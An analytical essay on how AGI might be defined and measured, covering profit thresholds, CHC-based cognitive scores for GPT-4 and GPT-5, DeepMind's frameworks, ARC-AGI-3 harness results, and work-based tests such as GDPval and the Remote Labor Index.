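Google and Meta each sell well over $100 billion of advertising a year, and each has made more than $100 billion in profit over its history. It would be wrong to credit all of this to the ranking software, though, and the right share depends on what one imagines in its place. Take an invented platform that sells $150 billion of advertising a year:

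- With last year's version of the software, it would sell $145 billion, so the latest improvements are worth $5 billion.
- With simple rules that a person could write, such as showing running shoes to members of running clubs, it would sell $110 billion, so the AI is worth $40 billion.
- With advertisements chosen at random, it would sell $50 billion, so choosing them well is worth $100 billion.

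Simple rules seem the fairest comparison for a profit test, because a business without AI would use them. If the AI costs $10 billion a year more to run than the rules, it adds $30 billion a year to profit, and the total passes $100 billion in the fourth year.

The same method would also credit the platform's users with the full $150 billion, because without them it would sell no advertising. The credits then add up to more than the platform's sales. The iPhone could be credited with a share too, since Asymco's list of services that make money through iOS includes Instagram and Google Maps. The same dollar of advertising could therefore count once as value from the iPhone and again as value from Meta's software.

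Nobody can therefore say exactly how much this kind of AI has earned, whereas the iPhone's sales are in audited accounts. But advertising on this scale has gone on for many years, so the AI's share would have to be very small for the total to be below $100 billion. It is hard to believe that the companies would spend so much on improving software that contributed so little. If this is right, a large profit isn't enough to make even an AI system AGI.

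### Would it help to count only OpenAI's systems?

The reported term was even narrower because it covered only systems that OpenAI had developed, so neither Apple's phones nor Meta's advertising software could have triggered it. This is a fair point about the contract. Similarly, if a university gives a degree to any enrolled student who passes the final exam, the fact that a passer-by could also pass is not an objection to the rule.

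However, the restriction doesn't make profit a valid test of intelligence. Suppose Meta sold OpenAI its advertising software and the business around it, and OpenAI's engineers then rebuilt the software as their own. OpenAI would have a system able to generate $100 billion, but it would be as narrow as it was at Meta. If the software wasn't AGI before the sale, it wouldn't become AGI because OpenAI owned it.

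A defender of the profit threshold could fall back on treating it as a prediction. In 2023 OpenAI was selling access to language models that could attempt almost any task involving text. The negotiators might reasonably have guessed that these models would have to become generally intelligent before they could earn $100 billion. The profit would then be a usable sign of AGI, though not what AGI consists of. The iPhone doesn't refute this guess, because it was never that sort of product, but it does make the guess look less safe. A product that millions of people use every day can make a company very rich without thinking for them, and because the threshold is cumulative and has no deadline, a chatbot that is useful but not generally intelligent would have plenty of time to reach it.

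### Helping workers and replacing them

A defender of the profit test could also argue that the iPhone makes the wrong kind of profit. A courier uses a phone to find an address and collect a signature, but still has to drive the van and carry the parcel. AGI, as many people imagine it, would do the work in the courier's place. Perhaps the test should count only the profit that comes from replacing workers.

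You can't tell from a company's accounts whether its software helps workers or replaces them. Suppose an insurer has ten clerks who each process 100 claims a day. One software company offers a tool that lets each clerk process 125, so eight clerks can handle all 1,000 claims. Another offers a system that processes 200 claims a day without a clerk, which leaves 800 for eight clerks to do at their usual pace. Either way, the insurer saves two salaries and would pay up to that amount for the software, so the two software companies could charge the same price and report the same profit.

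Job losses aren't a reliable guide either, because they depend partly on how much work there is to do. If the insurer has a backlog, it might buy the tool, keep all ten clerks and process 1,250 claims a day. It could also buy the automatic system, keep all ten clerks and process 1,200.

Replacing people also doesn't require general intelligence. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators by doing one job well. And a system as intelligent as an educated adult could be used only to help people, for example as a tutor or research assistant. So whether a technology helps people or replaces them doesn't show whether it is generally intelligent, though the difference matters a great deal to those whose jobs are at stake.

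The objection is partly right. An AI system that could replace people in almost every occupation would be very different from a telephone exchange, and few people would call it narrow. But the evidence for AGI would then be the range of work the system could take over, as in a work-based definition, and the size of the profit would no longer matter.

### A general-purpose phone

It is hard to call a smartphone "narrow" when the same device can be a camera, a map, a bank branch and a heart monitor. Counterpoint Research counted more than 2.5 million applications for the iPhone after its first decade. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads across many industries and changes how they work, as electricity did, and smartphones arguably qualify. One could even argue that the iPhone earned so much because it was so general, which would make high earnings a sign of generality.

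But although the phone has a wide range of uses, it can't work out new ones itself. Each of those 2.5 million applications exists because somebody saw a need and wrote a program to meet it. If no application covers a task, the phone can't do it until somebody writes one. An educated adult with an unfamiliar task can at least ask questions, try something and learn from the result.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument would be better without the word "narrow", because it depends only on the claim that the iPhone is not generally intelligent. That claim is true however many uses the iPhone has. The word does fit advertising software, which has few uses and can't work out new ones.

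### The profit tests that survive

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered AGI to be "an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit". If this is a complete definition, any AI that makes this profit is AGI, and the advertising software is a counterexample. The iPhone isn't an AI, so it is a counterexample only to a cruder definition that covers every kind of product, although it makes the flaw easier to see.

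The iPhone argument does not refute profit as a necessary condition for AGI. A rule that nothing is AGI unless it can make $100 billion is consistent with the iPhone making $250 billion without being AGI, just as a rule that pilots must have good eyesight is consistent with many people with good eyesight being unable to fly.

The iPhone argument also doesn't refute the combined test, which would require a system both to meet the Charter's definition and to be capable of earning the required profit. The iPhone and advertising software don't meet the Charter's definition, however much they earn. It seems likely that the 2023 agreement used this combined test, and if so, the iPhone argument doesn't apply to it.

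A counterexample to the combined test would have to be much stranger. It might be a system of thousands of separate programs, each as narrow as the software that picks advertisements and each better than people at one job, with another program passing every request to the right one. The system could do most of the work in today's economy without supervision, and it would surely make more than $100 billion. But it could not learn a new occupation, so somebody would have to build another program whenever one appeared. The system might well be AGI by the Charter's wording, but it would not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because the ability to keep learning is one of the ten they test.

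## How can human-level cognition be measured?

A cognitive definition of AGI needs a list of mental abilities, a way to test each one, and a human standard for comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the psychology of intelligence testing. Google DeepMind uses a different list and wants a stricter comparison with people. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns something new, which is not central to either list.

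### Where the ten domains come from

Hendrycks and colleagues build on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to see which results were correlated.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce the correlations between test scores. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and pattern puzzles. Vocabulary and general knowledge scores correlate at 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Number series and pattern puzzle scores also correlate at 0.7, but each verbal test correlates with each puzzle test at only 0.4. Two hidden quantities could produce these correlations. A psychologist might call the one that affects the verbal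 tests "knowledge" and the one that affects the puzzle tests "reasoning". To produce the 0.4 correlations, the two quantities must themselves correlate at about 0.57 (0.4 divided by 0.7). In this example, people who know more also tend to reason better, so a third quantity, which psychologists call *g*, for general intelligence, may affect both.

CHC theory has the same three layers, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, the middle one has 16 broad abilities, and *g* is at the top. Kevin McGrew, who combined Carroll's layers with the earlier work of Cattell and Horn, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

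Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the 16 broad abilities: smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, physical coordination, physical speed and specialist knowledge. They then merged mental speed with reaction time and split long-term memory into storing and retrieving, which brought the total back to ten. The split affects the results because current models are worst at storing new memories. A model that fails completely at storage loses ten points out of 100, rather than the five it would lose if storage were half of a single memory domain.

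### Rebuilding the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each domain is worth 10% of the AGI score, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI. The ten points in a domain are divided among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for example, four points are for linking previously unrelated things (such as a face and a name), three for remembering the gist of a story or event, and three for exact recall.

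Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and people grade the answers by hand. Graders can therefore use the best tests available at the time and reword questions to catch a system that has memorised the answers. But two graders can reach different totals, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence of a difference in ability. GPT-5 scored 58% in an earlier version of the paper and 57% in the current one.

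The table shows the points for each domain, with a typical task.

| Domain | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
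| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a draft from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but unevenly. Mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing account for 17 of those points, and sight and hearing for another ten. Neither kind of long-term memory improved, and neither did speed. GPT-5 got four points for retrieval because it produces ideas and words fluently, but none of the four available for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One test question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is to point out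 that he never fought one.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published AGI score for a 2026 model. Results on other tests suggest that newer models would score higher, especially on reasoning, but full marks for reasoning would add only three points to GPT-5's total. A model that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%.

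It is also unclear how a person would score. The definition refers to a "well-educated adult", but Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat would lose three points. If so, many well-educated adults would fall short of the score a system needs to count as AGI.

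### The average and the weakest domain

Adding up the domain scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. GPT-5 gets ten points for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so a reader who sees only its 57% total would not know that the model could retain nothing new. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with their use of an average.

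The opposite rule would give a system the score of its weakest domain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and the measure would show none of the progress between them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between. He uses a family of averages known as generalised means. To compute one, raise each of the ten scores to a power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and raise that to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores count for more, and at minus infinity only the weakest counts. For a system with two domains, at 90% and 10%, the results are:

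- 50% when *p* is 1
- 30% as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean)
- 18% when *p* is −1 (the harmonic mean)
- 10% at minus infinity

Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

Fourati's approach makes the problem with the ordinary average easy to see, but its numbers depend on some arbitrary choices. The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% of full marks, it would have been about 39%. The weakest-domain rule has a similar problem, because its result depends on how finely someone divides the domains. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory would raise GPT-5's lowest score from 0% to 20% without any change to the model.

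Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. If the match were more than a coincidence, Opus 5 should have hardly any weak domains, and no published profile shows that.

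### Capability contortions

A weakness such as GPT-5's gap in memory can be hard to notice in everyday use. People can work around a weakness by using one of the system's strengths, which makes the system look more general than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions."

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Suppose an AI assistant helps manage a building project that produces 10,000 words of letters and reports every working day. The model can't store any of this permanently, so each morning its software feeds it the whole file again. On day 20 it has to read 200,000 words before it can answer a question. By then it has read 2.1 million words in total, whereas a human colleague would have read 200,000. The assistant has only a large working memory and a file that somebody else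 keeps, though the builder may feel that it remembers the project. Each day the file takes more computation to process, important details get lost in it, and eventually it no longer fits in the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues think genuine long-term memory might need a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

Web search can similarly hide unreliable recall. A model that looks up Napoleon's campaigns is less likely to invent one, but it still can't distinguish accurate recall from fabrication.

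People also use workarounds, and few would call a doctor unintelligent for keeping notes on her patients. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. But they accept that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

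### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind first tried to measure progress towards AGI in a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues. The paper rated systems separately on performance and generality, so a chess program could be superhuman at chess and have no generality. It compared performance with that of skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of them, an "expert" system as well as 90%, and a "virtuoso" system as well as 99%. An "emerging" system, the level below these, is about as good as an unskilled person. *AGI Defined*, a summary from the time, reports that the paper placed the large models of 2023 at "emerging AGI". The levels were useful as vocabulary, but the paper did not include a set of tests, so nobody could use it to settle an argument about a particular system.

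The March 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues goes further towards a test. It lists ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues', but it has no separate domain for mathematics and gives much more prominence to attention, metacognition and social cognition.

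The procedure has three steps. First, evaluators test a system on many private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. Next, a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators report the percentage of people the system beats on each of the ten faculties. They don't combine these percentages into an overall score, so a strong result on one faculty can't hide a weak result on another.

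The big improvement is that real people set the standard, but it may still be higher than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. But if people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them (one half to the tenth power). The scores are related, so the true share would be larger, but probably still a small minority.

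DeepMind's framework for measuring human-level cognition has not yet produced results. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are too public and leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind launched a public competition to fill those gaps when it announced the framework.

### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet objects to lists of skills because a developer can give a system a skill through enough training. A system that has practised on millions of maths problems may be good at maths without being able to learn anything else. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

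The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its current test, a set of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that knowledge from books should not help. Each game has several levels that build on what the player has already worked out.

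ARC Prize scores each level a system completes by dividing a typical person's number of actions by the system's and squaring the result. If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Because of the squaring, a system that relies on blind trial and error scores close to zero. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a system gets only a little extra credit for using fewer actions than the person.

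ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and accepted it if at least two of them finished. By that standard, it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would probably score well below 100%. The human baseline for the number of actions is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

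### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games in September. The scores differ because of what the model could keep between moves.

A language model answers one request at a time, and each move in a game is a new request. Separate software, called a harness, controls what the model receives with each request. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed older material when the record became too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Provider Adapter harness was also faster and cheaper.

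Keeping earlier work seems to have mattered more than thinking hard about each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard harness result of 62.7%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol got its score in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

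It is unclear which of Astra's scores better measures its intelligence. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and using one harness for every company's models makes the results comparable. OpenAI had already complained in July that the Standard harness puts its models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed records.

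OpenAI has a good point, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago. A test that erases that memory is harder for the machine than for the people it is compared with. Chollet has largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that settings are fair if they are general-purpose and available to all customers, but software built for the benchmark is not. The 99.9% therefore seems a reasonable measure of what Astra can do as a product, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

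Astra has passed the human standard by ARC Prize's own measure. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The games also don't test long-term memory as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, so a system could score 99.9% on them and be unable to say the next day which games it had played.

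Practice is another worry, since Chollet's measure only works if the tasks are new to the system. The ARC-AGI-3 paper says the benchmark's two predecessors probably lost that novelty. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although nobody had given it the numbering. Prior exposure may also have helped Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the test, and it isn't direct evidence about Astra. But a high score is most convincing in the first months of a new test, before anyone can prepare for it.

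### Does a theory about people fit machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree produces no differences, so factor analysis can't detect it, however important it is. Machines may lack exactly these abilities. The tests also rely on patterns among people that may not hold for machines. For example, GPT-5 combines a perfect mathematics score with an inability to form new memories, which no healthy adult does. Somebody who solves one kind of logic puzzle can usually solve others, so we can learn a lot about a person from a short test. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may pass the same test but fail at other kinds of puzzle.

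Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they use the theory as a checklist. They found the gap because they test mathematics and memory separately, rather than assuming that a system good at mathematics also has a good memory. They also include questions that almost every adult would get right, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. This answers much of the objection, but not the part about practice. A checklist can show that a system has failed at something important more reliably than it can show that the system has the ability behind a correct answer.

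Defenders of the approach can also argue that psychologists developed the theory long before anyone wanted to judge AI, so no AI company could have shaped it to suit its product. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the theory with this independence, but adds that the machine tests, the weights and the pass mark were all chosen recently.

The choice of weights noticeably changes the score. GPT-5's 57% would rise to 66% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, and fall to 50% if working memory and the two kinds of long-term memory did. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and defend theirs as a way to reward breadth. No choice of weights would take GPT-5 to 100%, so disagreement over the weights affects claims about how close a system is to AGI more than claims about whether it has reached AGI.

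Another possible omission is physical skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. That seems right for a cognitive definition, since a person who loses the use of her hands doesn't become less intelligent. But mental and physical skill are hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues count the control of a body or robot as part of generation, and planning a movement through a crowded kitchen is surely a mental task, even if carrying it out is not.

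A more radical objection is that there is no such thing as general intelligence to measure. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has called it an outmoded concept. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, makes a related argument from the history of intelligence testing. It argues that people were tempted to treat intelligence as one thing when it is a set of interrelated abilities. On this view, the question of whether a machine has human-level intelligence has no single answer.

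The objection is strong against a single score but much weaker against a profile of separate abilities. It is clear what it means for a system to remember yesterday's conversation, even if the meaning of "general intelligence" is unclear. The term AGI could still be used more modestly, as a label for a system that has every ability on a list, but people would have to agree on the list.

### Has AI already reached human level?

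In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego answer yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think the conclusion is straightforward once people clear up some confusions, compare machines with humans fairly and avoid judging intelligence by how human it looks. Johnson, in the university's account, links their claim to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass as human in a written conversation.

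This conflicts with the 57% for GPT-5, but the disagreement is mostly about how many gaps a general intelligence may have. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories but still able to reason, joke and play chess. Most people would say she has general intelligence and a serious disability. If they are right, it is unfair to deny that a machine is intelligent because it scores zero in one area. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept that the machine is intelligent, since they define AGI as matching a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognitive abilities, which the person with amnesia doesn't do either.

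Chen and colleagues therefore have a good case that current systems have some form of general intelligence, but a weaker case that they are human-level if that means having the full range of human abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not equal a well-educated adult, because parity requires matching the whole profile of abilities. Newer systems might do better, but that would need to be tested.

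Other replies were cautious but did not reject the claim outright. *Turing cycles* suggests that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. On Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, one commenter was less confident than Chen and colleagues and preferred to ask what happens inside the AI systems, for example whether they build systematic models of the world and use them to produce their answers. Evidence about this could help with the problem of practice, because it might distinguish a system that has understood a puzzle from one that has seen many like it.

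### Know-how, cost and adoption

Even a perfect cognitive test would leave out much of what an employer wants to know. It would not measure adoption, and a system could get full marks without having the specialist know-how to price an insurance policy or repair a lift.

The scores don't include cost either. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people did, but at these prices a company would hire people to play them.

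## Is doing most paid work a better test than making a profit?

A work-based definition of AGI is a better test of general intelligence than a profit threshold, because a system can only meet it by doing many different things well. A single product can earn $100 billion without being able to do most people's jobs. However, "most work" is much harder to measure than profit. It can mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages, and a system can pass by one measure and fail by another.

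### The Charter's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Anyone judging whether a system meets this definition would have to interpret every phrase in it.

"Highly autonomous" rules out tools that need a person to direct each step. But employees aren't fully autonomous, since they take instructions and ask their managers questions. A system that reports to a manager once a week would presumably qualify and one that needs correcting every five minutes would not, but the Charter doesn't settle the cases in between.

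"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. A translation system might beat the average translator but lose to a patent specialist. It also doesn't specify what tools the humans have. An accountant with an AI assistant is much harder to beat than one with a spreadsheet, and if the humans can use the latest AI, the standard rises every time a better model comes out. The definition also leaves out cost. A system that drafted perfect contracts for $50,000 each would outperform lawyers on quality, but hardly anyone would use it.

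"Economically valuable work" presumably means paid work, which leaves out raising one's own children, even though that is valuable to the economy. The wording doesn't exclude physical work, whereas METR's definition covers only non-physical work. "Most" must mean more than half, but it is unclear whether that is half of all tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

Higher profits don't bring the iPhone or the advertising software at Google and Meta closer to passing this test. The iPhone fails under any interpretation. It needs a person to tell it what to do, and although it beats people at arithmetic and navigation, those are a tiny part of paid work. The advertising software fails because it does only one job.

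### An older test and a stricter one

Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a similar test in 2005, called the employment test, to replace the Turing test. To pass, programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

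Nilsson's standard is lower than the Charter's in one way, since a machine only has to do a job acceptably, not better than people. But he also argued for general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special machine for each. The Charter leaves out this requirement, and without it a collection of thousands of narrow programs might count as AGI.

Replacement AI is a much stricter standard than either test. It must do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which Hendrycks and colleagues say would make human labour "economically obsolete".

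The conditions on cost and physical work make a large difference. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A robot that cost $200 an hour and folded hotel sheets better than any housekeeper could count towards the Charter's definition, but not towards Replacement AI.

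Even Replacement AI might not put everyone out of work. If there were too few computers and robots to do all the work, their owners would use them where they added the most value. Hiring people for the rest could still be profitable, though the wages might be very low.

### Counting tasks or wages

Suppose all the paid work in an economy consists of 100 tasks, and total wages are $100. A system does 60 of the tasks better than people can, but these are low-paid tasks, such as sorting mail and booking meetings, and account for only $40 of the wages. The system passes the test if "most" means most tasks, but fails if it means most wages.

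Wages are usually a better choice than the number of tasks, because that number depends on how finely somebody divides the work. "Write the monthly report" could be one task or five (collecting the figures, checking them, drawing the charts, writing the text and proofreading it). Dividing it into five would credit a system that can write reports with four extra tasks, but the wages for the report would stay the same.

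However, wages are an imperfect measure of value because they reflect bargaining power, licensing rules and discrimination as well as how much good the work does. A test weighted by wages treats an hour of a corporate lawyer's work as worth several hours of a care worker's, and some people will think the care worker's hour is worth more.

### Why the test needs a base year

Another problem with wages is that a successful AI system changes them. Suppose a new system outperforms people at work worth $60 of every $100 that an economy spends on labour, so it passes the test with 60%. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, to $6. The other work still costs $40, so the system's share falls to $6 of $46, or about 13%, and it now fails the test.

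The system's share fell because it made the work cheap, as people expect AGI to do, not because it got worse. If buyers spend the $54 they saved on work that only people can do, the total returns to $100 and the system's share falls to 6%. If the test measures work at current prices, a system could therefore qualify as AGI on the day of its release and lose that status as customers adopted it.

The remedy is to choose a base year from before the system had much effect and value all later work at that year's wages. In the example, the system would keep its 60% however cheap its work became. Economists do something similar when they measure growth at constant prices, so that a fall in the price of televisions doesn't look like a fall in the number produced.

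A base year eventually becomes outdated, though. In 1850 farming employed more Americans than any other industry, so tractors and combine harvesters would do well on a test with 1850 as its base year, even though they are not AGI. The test also needs to include jobs that have appeared since the base year. A sensible rule might keep prices fixed but add new occupations every few years, and report the result with and without them.

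### GDPval

OpenAI has built its own test of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list, following international health standards. To score a model, other people from the same occupation read the request and rank two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a human. The model's main score is the share of comparisons in which its work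 was judged at least as good as the professional's.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%. GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude produced better-looking documents and slides. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, puts the best score in February 2026 at 74%, by GPT-5.2 Pro.

These scores include ties, but the Charter requires a system to outperform people. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright and tied 14%. Another version of GPT-5.2 scored 71% but won only 50%, so on a strict reading it did not outperform professionals at most of the tasks. The results also depend to some extent on the graders' taste. Two human experts agreed only 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's writing style may sometimes have revealed which work was its own.

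Even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that a system met the Charter's definition. The test leaves out physical work and anything that requires confidential information, a company's own software, tacit knowledge built up over a long time or a conversation with another person. It also has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so the score is not weighted by employment or wages.

Many of the tasks are also fairly short. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of seven hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours for the public tasks. The difference is probably due to a few very long tasks that raise the average. *Joules-to-GDP* also introduces 83 tasks, with a median of four hours, from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager.

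OpenAI reportedly didn't include GDPval in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as at the forefront of professional work and gives its scores in mathematics, puzzle games and cybersecurity. GDPval is the company's own measure of economically valuable work, so it would have been an obvious score to publish. The omission isn't evidence that Astra did badly, since OpenAI may have thought that GDPval scores were too close to the maximum to be interesting.

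Live Science's report that Astra ranked low on a test of 44 occupations doesn't fill the gap. The test may be a version of GDPval that the firm Artificial Analysis runs, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. As Brand and Burnham point out, that version includes no human work, so it can't show whether any model outperforms a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index

Experts wrote the GDPval tasks for the test, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real projects, most of them collected from freelancers on Upwork. Hendrycks left economic measurement out of his definition of AGI, but he helped to build this separate test for it as one of the paper's senior authors.

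One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An AI system gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The judges agreed about 94% of the time, much more often than the expert judges on GDPval, perhaps because most of the AI work was obviously bad; some systems, for example, delivered eight seconds of video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

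In October 2025, the best system, the AI agent Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, the 10 November ranking had Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

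Some of this improvement comes from better working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had a time limit of one hour and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work before delivery. The 2.5% was therefore probably too low for the models of 2025. But the conditions can't explain everything, since the older Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in the July tests. (Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 a project against $50.)

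The budgets show why Replacement AI's cost condition matters. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every attempt and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, while the freelancers charged an average of $633. The actual cost was lower because Fable 5 didn't always use the whole budget, but a client would have had to check every delivery to find the acceptable ones.

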